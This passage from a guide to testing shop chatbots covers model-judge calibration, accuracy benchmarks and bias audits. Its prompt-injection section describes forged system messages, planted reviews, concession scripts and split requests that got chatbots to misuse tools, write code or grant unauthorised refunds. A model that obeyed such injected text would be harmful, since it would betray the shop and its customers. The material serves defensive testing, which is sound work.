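Few policy owners will read 2,400 answers, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer, scoring instructions, and usually a reference answer or the retrieved passages. It produces a verdict or a score.

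Language models used as judges can score answers too highly. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered students' questions about university policy. Human raters gave its answers an average of 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, while a judge using GPT-5.4 and the same scale gave them 1.44. The averages for groundedness were much closer, at 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from the humans. The judge was given the retrieved passages, which probably made groundedness easier to assess than correctness.

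Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, human raters accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, but the model judge accepted only 62.1%. The judge tended to reject answers that were factually right but not specific enough. A shop therefore cannot assume that its chatbot's true accuracy is at least as high as the judge's score, or guess which way to adjust that score.

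The remedy is calibration, in which people and the judge score the same sample of answers. The shop then calculates the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In *Beyond Case Law*, people considered 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% incorrect. The judge accepted 61.2% of all answers in agreement with people, a sensitivity of 85% (61.2/72.0), and rejected 27.1% in agreement with them, a specificity of 96.8% (27.1/28.0).

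*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct the judge's overall score. The standard correction is:

Estimated true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with the same two rates accepts 80% of the furniture shop's answers. The estimated accuracy is (0.80 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), or about 94%. Without the correction, the chatbot's error rate would appear to be 20%, more than three times the estimated 6%.

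The corrected estimate is reliable only if the judge is calibrated well. If the chatbot is 96% accurate, a random sample of 100 answers will contain about four wrong ones, far too few to measure specificity. The shop needs a larger sample or a supply of known wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the judge is poor, because the formula's denominator approaches zero. It also advises against using a judge calibrated on one model's answers to compare several models without good reason. Otherwise, a shop choosing between two vendors might overrate the one whose style the judge accepts more readily.

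Even with good calibration, the result depends on whose judgement the shop treats as correct. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges with two human annotators. Each annotator labelled a separate sample of claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims, and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. One judge rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The shop's policy owner has to decide whether "we usually refund within a week" is an acceptable version of "within five working days" before the shop can determine which judge is right.

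### How testers worked in Singapore's pilot

The testers in the 2025 Assurance Pilot ran into most of these problems. The deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete output, but no public benchmark covered their internal documents. Finding or creating suitable test data was a major challenge in 13 of the 17 projects.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Tests of that size can find common errors and measure a failure rate of several per cent, but they will usually miss an error that affects one customer in a thousand. Human reviewers and model judges were the most common ways to score the output. One was used for 13 of the 17 applications and the other for 14, but the AI Verify Foundation's text and table differ on which was which. Most testers who used model judges also had people calibrate the judges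 extensively.

The test at Changi General Hospital shows how to rely less on a judge. The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended when each patient should return for a check-up. Besides comparing the final text with an expert's version, the testing firm SoftServe made two checks that ordinary software could do. It compared the key facts the model had extracted with an expert-approved list, and it ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should have been. A furniture shop could similarly calculate from the delivery date whether a return was still possible, and compare the result with the chatbot's answer.

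Such checks need access to what happens inside the application. In four of the 17 cases, testers complained that they could not trace the intermediate steps in enough detail. In three cases, they had trouble repeating their results, partly because the application gave different responses to the same input.

### GOV.UK Chat

Companies seldom publish accuracy figures for their chatbots, so the British government's figures are useful. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including groundedness, factual accuracy, completeness and reliability. Each new version of the chatbot had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others.

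The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and staff scored 1,084 of the answers by hand. In the second, 641 users of the government's app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the chatbot's scope. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Both experts and automated tools scored answers.

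An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, and many of the 10% that failed still answered part of the question correctly. The chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer.

Sampling error is probably a minor concern. If the 90% came from the 1,338 reviewed answers, its margin of error would be only about 1.6 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the 90% is an average across all topics. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax questions in its own test in May 2026, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Both findings could easily be true, because a chatbot can be much better on passport applications than on capital gains. The furniture shop should therefore report its scores by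 topic, because correct answers to hundreds of easy questions about opening hours could hide wrong answers about returns.

The length of an answer can also affect its accuracy. The Open Data Institute built a benchmark of questions about British public services and tested general-purpose models on it. The models' accuracy varied widely and fell when the researchers made the answers shorter. Shops tend to want short replies that fit a small chat window, so they should test their chatbots at the length customers will see.

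The government opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of its app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) explains that this let the team observe how people used it in real conditions before the official launch in May. Automated monitoring continues to flag possible errors for people to review. A shop can monitor its own chatbot on a smaller scale by scoring a random sample of live conversations each month, which would also reveal questions missing from the original test.

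### Customer-service benchmarks

Public benchmarks show how well current models handle customer service in general, but they cannot test a shop's own policies. The best-known family began with τ-bench, in which a model acts as an agent for an airline or an online shop. The model talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to change records, and must follow written rules on matters such as refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, because explicit rules make violations easy to detect. *τ-knowledge* (2026), from the company Sierra, reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks in the older versions on the first try.

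Shi and colleagues built τ-Knowledge, the banking benchmark, to be much harder. On average, its 97 tasks each require information from 18.6 documents and about ten tool calls. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and then raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles her requests in that order will fail.

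When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and 9.3% in all four attempts. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. The model could evidently do some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever, like the imaginary chatbot that always fails on the same 12 questions. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account paid the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards.

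The best first-try score has roughly doubled in nine months, though the test conditions differed somewhat. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on the first try and 20.6% in all four of four tries. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%.

The score of 51.3% is more relevant to a shop that wants its chatbot to handle exchanges, refunds and delivery changes in a single conversation than to one that only wants it to answer questions about returns. Most of those questions need only one or two documents, so the score does not imply that a chatbot would get half of them wrong. The benchmark also checks whether the bank's records are correct at the end, not whether the agent's statements are accurate. An agent can therefore give the customer a false answer and still pass, provided that the answer does not change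 what either of them does next.

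## Prompt injection and how resistance to it is measured

Accuracy tests measure how well a chatbot answers customers who want correct information. But some customers try to get a refund that the shop doesn't owe them, and outsiders may plant text that changes the answers other people get. Testers measure how well a chatbot resists such attacks by attacking it themselves and calculating the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the goal they set. The result depends heavily on which goals they choose, how persistent they are, and whether they attack the model alone or the whole chatbot.

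### Why the weakness exists

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Instructions and user text can't be separated this way for a language model, because everything it reads arrives as one sequence of tokens.

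Developers label each message with a role: "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the chatbot's own replies, and "tool" for search results and other material from software. Providers use these roles to train models to give the system prompt the most authority and text from tools the least, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The training uses examples in which a user tries to override the system prompt and the model refuses.

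This ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail in ways a password check would not. It also depends on correct labels. If the software around the model labels an outsider's text as a system message, the model's training makes it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

An indirect injection, planted in content that the chatbot reads, can do damage for longer than a direct one typed into the chat. A malicious review, for example, can affect every customer whose question retrieves it until someone removes it.

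### Plugins that give outsiders too much authority

Kaya and colleagues examined how 17 chatbot plugins handle these labels. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024. Small businesses typically use such plugins. The study left out the big customer-service platforms, which the researchers considered less prone to these faults.

With eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, the visitor's browser sent the earlier conversation back with each new message, and the plugin did not check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could therefore insert fake messages into the conversation, and seven of the eight plugins accepted forged system messages as well. The researchers tested one of these plugins on 300 live websites by trying to obtain the system prompt. Asking for it worked on 1% of the chatbots, and a forged system message worked on 56%. Of the prompts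 they obtained, 97% included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's subject.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could feed outsiders' text to the chatbot, because they collected text from the owner's website without separating product descriptions from customer reviews. The researchers sampled 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed reviews, and the researchers asked each of those shops' chatbots about a particular customer's complaint. Thirteen answered with details from the review, so those shops were already exposed to anyone who posted a malicious one. That is 13% of the sampled shops, but the figure covers only one plugin and is probably too low even for that one, since several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. Seven plugins also gave retrieved text the system label, so a model would treat a stranger's review as if the shop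 had written it.

To measure how much these faults matter, the researchers built a chatbot for a water-bottle shop and ran it on 11 models, ten times in each configuration. One goal of the attacks was to make the chatbot write computer code, to represent people using the shop's paid model for their own purposes. Such unauthorised tasks succeeded in 25–100% of cases when the attacker could break the role labels, compared with 0–25% when the labels stayed intact. Another goal was to make the chatbot use its staff-notification tool to send a malicious link to the whole company. The table shows the average results for the five OpenAI models, the only ones in the study that allowed extra system messages.

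| System prompt | Coding, forged system message | Coding, ordinary message | Tool misuse, forged system message | Tool misuse, ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 0% | 30% | 2% |
| Strict | 62% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Strict, with a ban on coding | 24% | 0% | 60% | 2% |

A strict system prompt made the coding attack much less successful, and a specific ban helped more. Neither protected the tool, and the forged messages worked twice as often under the strictest prompt as under the loosest. The researchers had not strengthened the tool's own instructions. When they added rules against misuse there, success rates fell by 40–75%.

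The correct labels did not protect every model either. With an ordinary customer message, the attackers misused the tool in every run on all three Gemini models, whichever system prompt the chatbot had.

The researchers also planted a review meant to make the chatbot promote a competitor's bottles to an innocent customer. This worked in about 5–10% of cases even when the chatbot had a strict prompt and the review had the tool label. Some of the larger models were especially vulnerable when the software added retrieved text to the system prompt, perhaps because they are better at following instructions.

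Newer models have replaced all 11, so these percentages are out of date. Switching to a better model does not fix the faults in the plugins, however. In October 2024, the researchers notified the makers of all eight plugins with the forgery problem. The maker of the most popular plugin had fixed the problem by December. The second most popular plugin began to log a warning about forged messages but still accepted them, because some customers' systems relied on being able to edit the conversation. The makers of the other six had not replied or had not fixed the problem when the study appeared.

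Before the warnings, none of the eight dashboards showed a forged message, and most of the 17 plugins did not show retrieved text either. A shop using such a dashboard might see a strange reply and be unable to find out what caused it.

### Customers who want a concession

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested whether customers could talk a chatbot into concessions that its policy did not allow, which would cost a shop more than getting its chatbot to write code. Zhang wrote 100 scripts covering ten kinds of service, from airlines to second-hand marketplaces, and tried them on five models. Two model judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far the model had gone along with the customer, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

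Success rates varied widely between services. About 56% of the attacks on airline support succeeded, compared with 28% at a hotel front desk, roughly 13–17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline, and 2–6% for a housing service, a healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace. Each service had an average of ten scripts, so some of this variation may reflect the scripts rather than the services. The result gives an airline reason to test its own chatbot, but it is weak evidence that a marketplace's chatbot would resist attacks.

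After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang estimated these success rates for the models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

Newer models have since superseded all five. The results still show that a deployer can't assume an upgrade will make its chatbot harder to manipulate, because GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older GPT-4o.

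The most effective scripts divided a request into parts that looked harmless separately, so an input filter that searches for suspicious phrases could easily miss them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 served as judges and were also among the models tested, which is not ideal, although they agreed on which types of script worked best.

Zhang scored only the first reply, but a real customer can keep arguing. The models also had no tools, so no one received money, and "success" means only that the model agreed in writing to a concession or otherwise did what the customer asked. A shop's actual losses could be higher than the test suggests because customers persist, or lower because the refund software rejects what the model agreed to.

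### Injections on the public web

Kaya and colleagues and Zhang tested what attackers could do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had already published. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the main collection, about one page in 124,000 was affected. The real number must be higher, because the search could not find injections in unfamiliar wording and mostly missed other languages.

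Few of these injections targeted customer-support systems such as shops' chatbots, but those that did are serious because the systems may have access to customer records and transactions. Website owners had placed most of the injections on their own pages, often to disrupt programs that copy their content or to stop AI companies from using it. About 87% were invisible to human visitors. In the main collection, only 1.8% came from users, for example in comments. The researchers found 157 injections meant to make a system run destructive commands and 13 meant to extract confidential information.

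They then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages. In 5,200 trials, the models followed the planted instruction less than 2% of the time. The worst result was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Removing the page's formatting also removes the clues that an instruction was hidden or came from somewhere unusual. This matters for shops because chatbot plugins mostly convert web pages to plain text before the model reads them, as Kaya and colleagues found. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it, so a warning in a chatbot's reply does not prove that the attack failed.

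For now, a furniture shop's chatbot is more likely to face a customer trying to get a refund than a review in which a stranger has planted instructions. But planting such a review costs almost nothing. The shop's own web designer could also cause trouble by adding hidden instructions to keep out other companies' bots, because the shop's chatbot may read them too if it collects its text from the same pages.

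### What developers report in 2026

Model developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The table shows attack success rates, converted from figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). Anthropic's figures are for the models with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

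| Model | Setting | Success rate | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct injection | 0.01% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | 0.21% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, writing code | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, operating a computer | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, using a web browser | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect, using a web browser | 31.5% | 0.08% |

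These are large improvements. OpenAI's earlier result for indirect injection was equivalent to 3.77%, about 18 times the new one. In Anthropic's browser test, the newer Opus model resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.8, even without safeguards.

The two companies used different attacks and gave the models different tasks, so their figures can't be compared. OpenAI also trains and tests its models against the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, so they may do less well against attackers that use other methods. Resistance also varies between models from the same company. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5.

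The setting can affect resistance even more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's previous generation resisted attacks typed into the chat well but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content.

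None of the tests in the table used a shop's chatbot. The zero for Opus 5 came from a test inside Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming material for injections and block dangerous actions. A shop that rents the model and connects it to a cheap plugin may have neither safeguard. The shop can use the system card to choose between models, but it should then test the chatbot it builds.

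### Fixed lists and persistent attackers

The simplest injection test tries a fixed list of known attacks on a chatbot. It costs little to run, and repeating it after each update shows whether an old weakness has returned. But developers learn to defend against well-known attacks, and eventually every new model passes. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for this reason. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card for covering only one setting, with attacks the company already knew.

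A real attacker adapts. He reads the chatbot's reply, works out what it objected to and tries something else, and he needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, his chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, the formula gives someone who makes 1,000 attempts an 88% chance of success. But the formula is too pessimistic over many attempts, as results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate was 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap apparently arises because some targets resist every attempt while others fail quickly.

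An average success rate can hide a weak point. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on operating a computer, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. An attacker who found that scenario would have succeeded about once in 13 tries. Testers should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of goals that an attacker achieved at least once.

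The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The article's title refers to the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack beat the safeguards. Even a perfect score on 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and real attackers will not be limited to those scenarios. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

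### Testing a shop's chatbot

Before testing its chatbot with attacks, the furniture shop should list everything the chatbot can say, reveal and do. A chatbot that only answers questions about returns can mislead customers but cannot give away money. For each item, the shop should decide what must never happen and what evidence would show that it happened.

| Power | Outcome to prevent | What counts as a successful attack |
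|---|---|---|
| Say | A false promise about returns | The reply presents a 60-day period as the shop's policy |
| Say | A false safety warning | The reply tells a customer about a recall that never happened |
| Reveal | Another customer's details | Any detail from a stranger's record appears in the reply |
| Do | A refund outside the policy | The refund software pays the money |

Test results depend on how a successful attack is defined. Suppose an attacker persuades the model to request a $500 refund, and the refund software rejects it because of the $200 limit. The attack failed because no money was paid, but the model did not resist it. The shop should record such cases separately, because they show how much its protection depends on the refund software. IMDA similarly suggests counting cases in which a chatbot tries but fails to comply with a request for sensitive data.

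For direct injection, IMDA recommends combining each goal with techniques of varying difficulty, including long conversations and the languages customers use. It describes how the firm AIDX tested customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. AIDX started with 68 questions about sensitive subjects such as race and religion, generated 680 adversarial prompts and applied ten attack techniques. Those questions suited a company worried about offensive replies, but they would not have tested a furniture shop's refund tool. Another tester, Advai, tested a fact-checking service with public collections of attacks and then wrote 386 prompts of its own, which proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to that service.

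To test for indirect injection, the shop lists every source the chatbot reads that an outsider can influence, such as reviews, uploaded photographs and emails. It then puts harmless test instructions into a private copy of those sources, so that real customers don't get altered answers. A tester asks ordinary customer questions that should make the chatbot retrieve the planted text. The chatbot passes if it treats that text as information and answers the question normally.

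Refunds are easy to score because payment records show whether money moved. Promises are harder to score and usually need human reviewers or a model judge, calibrated as they would be for accuracy tests. The shop should test each goal many times and let at least some testers adapt their attacks to the chatbot's replies. If it tries 20 attacks on each of 20 goals and eight of the 400 succeed, the overall success rate is 2%. But if all eight concern false safety warnings, attacks with that goal succeed 40% of the time, and the chatbot is not ready for customers.

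The shop also has to check that ordinary customers still get help. Suppose it installs a filter that stops 98% of injections and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages. If the chatbot receives 50,000 messages a month and 25 of them are attacks, the filter will block 24 or 25 attacks and about 500 legitimate messages, so more than nine in ten blocked messages will be legitimate. IMDA recommends testing a set of legitimate requests alongside the attacks and measuring how many the chatbot refuses. The set should include requests that sound suspicious, such as a customer asking the chatbot to ignore her last message because she gave the wrong order number.

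Finally, the shop repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools, because fixing one weakness can create another. After the warning from Kaya and colleagues, the most popular plugin's default prompts included a ban on coding, but its tool instructions were still just as easy to override.

### Limiting what the chatbot can do

Most defences try to make the model less likely to obey an injection. Providers train it to rank instructions, deployers write stricter prompts, and filters look for known attacks. Some companies also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, such markers helped moderately, though the effect varied by model. These measures reduce the success rate of attacks, but none guarantees that the model will refuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success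 rate as a meaningful risk.

Limits outside the model are more dependable, because persuading the model does not change them. The furniture shop's $200 limit alone would not have stopped the man who posed as the regional manager from getting $190, or from coming back for another $190. But the refund software could also have rejected any request made more than 30 days after delivery, allowed only one refund per item, and paid only to the card the customer originally used. With those checks, a successful injection would have got him only what the returns policy already allowed.

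The shop can require an employee to approve any claim the software cannot verify, such as that a table arrived scratched. This takes time, and an employee who approves 200 refunds a day may start approving them without reading the claims. The shop might therefore let the chatbot settle small claims automatically and send larger or repeated ones to staff. The important figure is then the most an attacker could take before someone noticed. If the shop allows $1,000 of unreviewed refunds a day and checks the accounts each morning, it knows roughly how much it could lose in a day, whatever the attack success rate.

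Similar limits work against indirect injection. The simplest is to keep reviews out of the material the chatbot searches, or to let it search them only when a customer asks what other buyers thought. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find the parts of a web page where visitors can write. On 30 pages from ten real shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents per page. Microsoft has developed a more general method called FIDES, which controls how information moves through a system, so protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

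A shop will find it harder to limit a chatbot's statements than its payments. A refund cap, for example, doesn't stop the chatbot from wrongly telling a customer that she has 60 days to return a sofa. The shop can have its software insert the return period from a database instead of having the model write it, but it can't do this for every subject. Someone who manipulates a chatbot into making a promise usually can't enforce it, but an innocent customer misled by someone else's injection may well have a claim.

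These limits make a chatbot less useful, especially if it needs approval for everything. As models improve, companies will be tempted to remove the checks. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours never needed many, but for one that can move money, the case for limits seems strong even if only 0.01% of attacks succeed. The checks are ordinary software, which the shop can test completely, and it would want most of them for its human staff anyway.

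### Leaks of customer data

A chatbot can leak personal information without any attack. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer-service conversations, apparently because the owners had supplied this material to make the answers more useful. IMDA therefore treats data leakage as a separate risk with its own tests. Unlike the cost of an undeserved refund, which a shop can absorb, the disclosure of a customer's home address cannot be undone.

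The best protection is to keep information the model doesn't need away from it. Before adding old support conversations to the chatbot's documents, the shop should remove names, addresses and order numbers. When a customer asks about an order, the lookup tool should return only orders belonging to the account she has logged in to. If the tool instead accepts any order number that appears in the conversation, the only protection is an instruction to the model, which someone may be able to override. A shop should also never put a password or a confidential discount code in the system prompt, because four of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied exposed it in plain text.

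To test for leaks, the shop can create imaginary customers whose records contain distinctive details, such as an email address that exists nowhere else. Testers log in as one customer and try to obtain another's details, using both ordinary questions and injections. If a distinctive detail appears in a reply, they know the chatbot leaked it rather than invented it. Software can search the replies for exact addresses and phone numbers, but people or a model judge have to look for less obvious disclosures, such as a hint that a neighbour has just ordered a cot.

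The main measure is the disclosure rate, the share of attempts that reveal something sensitive. IMDA advises breaking it down by type of data, since a chatbot may protect card numbers and still give out addresses. IMDA also warns against rewarding a chatbot that refuses everything. A customer must still be able to find out when her order will arrive, and the chatbot may need to confirm her own address to tell her.

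## Auditing a chatbot for bias

A chatbot can do well on accuracy and injection tests and still serve some customers worse than others. A chatbot that answers 92% of questions correctly might be right 93% of the time for 90% of customers and 83% of the time for the other 10%. If most of that 10% belong to one ethnic group, the business has a problem that the average score does not show. Auditors look for such problems by comparing results between groups, or by changing one detail about a customer and checking whether the answer changes.

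### Three problems called bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three problems:

- The chatbot makes different decisions or offers. For example, it gives Emily a goodwill refund and refuses one to Lakisha, whose circumstances are the same.
- The chatbot causes quality-of-service harm, for example by misreading questions in some dialects more often than in others.
- The chatbot writes demeaning content, such as a stereotype or a condescending explanation. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fleisig and others, who wrote to two OpenAI models in ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the replies. The replies to minoritized dialects contained more stereotypes and more condescension.

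Discrimination law mainly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

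If the chatbot refuses a customer named Lakisha a refund because of what her name suggests about her race, that looks like direct discrimination. If it refuses everyone in certain postcodes, and most residents there are Black, the claim would be for indirect discrimination. A claim about poor service to speakers of a dialect would usually be indirect too, because dialect is not a protected characteristic but is often linked to race or national origin. A demeaning reply can be direct discrimination if the customer's race prompted it, and British law can also treat it as harassment.

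The law that applies depends on the country and the business. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination by anyone who serves the public, including a furniture shop. In the United States, a federal statute gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, but it covers only intentional discrimination, so a shop whose chatbot accidentally misreads African American English would probably not violate it. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects as well as intentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give unequal-effect cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

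### How a chatbot can treat people differently without asking who they are

The furniture shop doesn't ask customers about their race or religion, but its chatbot may receive a customer's name from her account and her address from her order, and it always receives her own words. During training, language models learn what tends to appear alongside particular names, places and ways of writing, and these associations can affect a reply even if nobody intended it.

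The cause may also lie outside the model. A search component that matches words may find the wrong page when a customer's phrasing differs from the shop's. An input filter may classify harmless slang as abuse. Harvey and colleagues point out that the filters developers apply to training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities as harmful, which can leave a model less able to understand minoritized dialects.

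The shop can withhold names and addresses from the model when a question doesn't require them, but not the customer's dialect or language, because those are part of the question.

### Parity tests and perturbation tests

A parity test compares a chatbot's results across groups of people. If p_A and p_B are the shares of each group that got a good result, the two usual measures are:

- Difference = p_A − p_B
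- Ratio = p_B ÷ p_A

Suppose the shop's chatbot approved 300 of 400 refund requests from one group (75%) and 57 of 100 from another (57%). The approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.76. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and was not written for refunds.

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the shop calculates:

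z = (p_A − p_B) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here p is the approval rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of requests from each group. If the chatbot treated both groups alike, z would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The shop's figures give a z of about 3.6, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

The difference could still have an innocent cause, such as more people in the second group asking after the 30-day limit. The shop should therefore also compare the share of valid requests that the chatbot refused in each group. It also has to know which group each customer belongs to. American lenders often lack this information, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses, which misclassifies some people.

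A perturbation test avoids the problem of unlike customers by sending the same request twice with only one personal attribute changed. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average effect over n pairs is:

Effect = (1/n) × Σ(y_A − y_B)

Testers can also report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the result changed. Some results flip by chance, so the shop should first send identical requests twice and measure how often the result changes. If 3% of results flip when the requests are identical and 4% flip when the name changes, the name probably makes little difference.

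A perturbation test gives better evidence of what caused a difference, but it finds only the effects the tester thought to look for. It can also miss a neutral rule with unequal effects. If the chatbot refuses refunds to everyone in a certain postcode, changing the customer's name will not change the answer, but a parity test of real refunds may reveal the unequal effect.

### How many questions an audit needs

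Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly when customers write in standard English and 86% when they write in another dialect. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (testers call this 80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If it uses different questions for each group, the number it needs per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

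The middle term is 0.09 + 0.1204 = 0.2104 and the squared gap is 0.0016, so the audit needs about 1,030 questions per group, or 2,060 in total. A test with a few hundred questions would give a useful accuracy score but would probably miss a gap of four points.

Asking the same questions in both dialects can reduce this number considerably. Some questions are hard in any dialect, and a paired test removes their effect because they count equally against both versions. Suppose the chatbot fails on 8% of the questions in both versions, on another 2% only in standard English, and on another 6% only in the other dialect. The failure rates are still 10% and 14%. For a paired test, the formula becomes:

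n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here d is the share of questions on which the two versions differ (8%), and g is the gap (4%). The shop now needs about 385 questions, each asked twice, which makes 770 answers instead of 2,060. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of answers needed if failures in one dialect are unrelated to failures in the other. The versions would then differ on about 21% of the questions, and the formula would again give about 1,030 questions.

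Testing many groups also raises the chance of finding bias where there is none. If the chatbot treats everyone equally and the shop runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 tests, it is about 64%. If an auditor tests 20 groups and reports only the one "significant" result, that result is weak evidence of bias.

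The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It makes real differences harder to detect, so many researchers prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. The tester sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot treats both groups equally. With m tests, the tester finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. If five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the tester would report three differences under this procedure and one under Bonferroni's correction.

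### The audit of Amazon's Rufus

The Rufus audit was a perturbation test that varied dialect. Harvey and colleagues designed it partly in response to faults they found in earlier research. In one well-known study, Hofmann and others used pairs of tweets, each an original in African American English and a crowdworker's "translation" into standard English. The crowdworkers had instructions to expand acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, so the translations were also more formal. They sometimes removed contractions and swear words too, although they had instructions to keep nearly all swearing. In more than 10% of the pairs, common swear words appeared more often in the original than in the translation.

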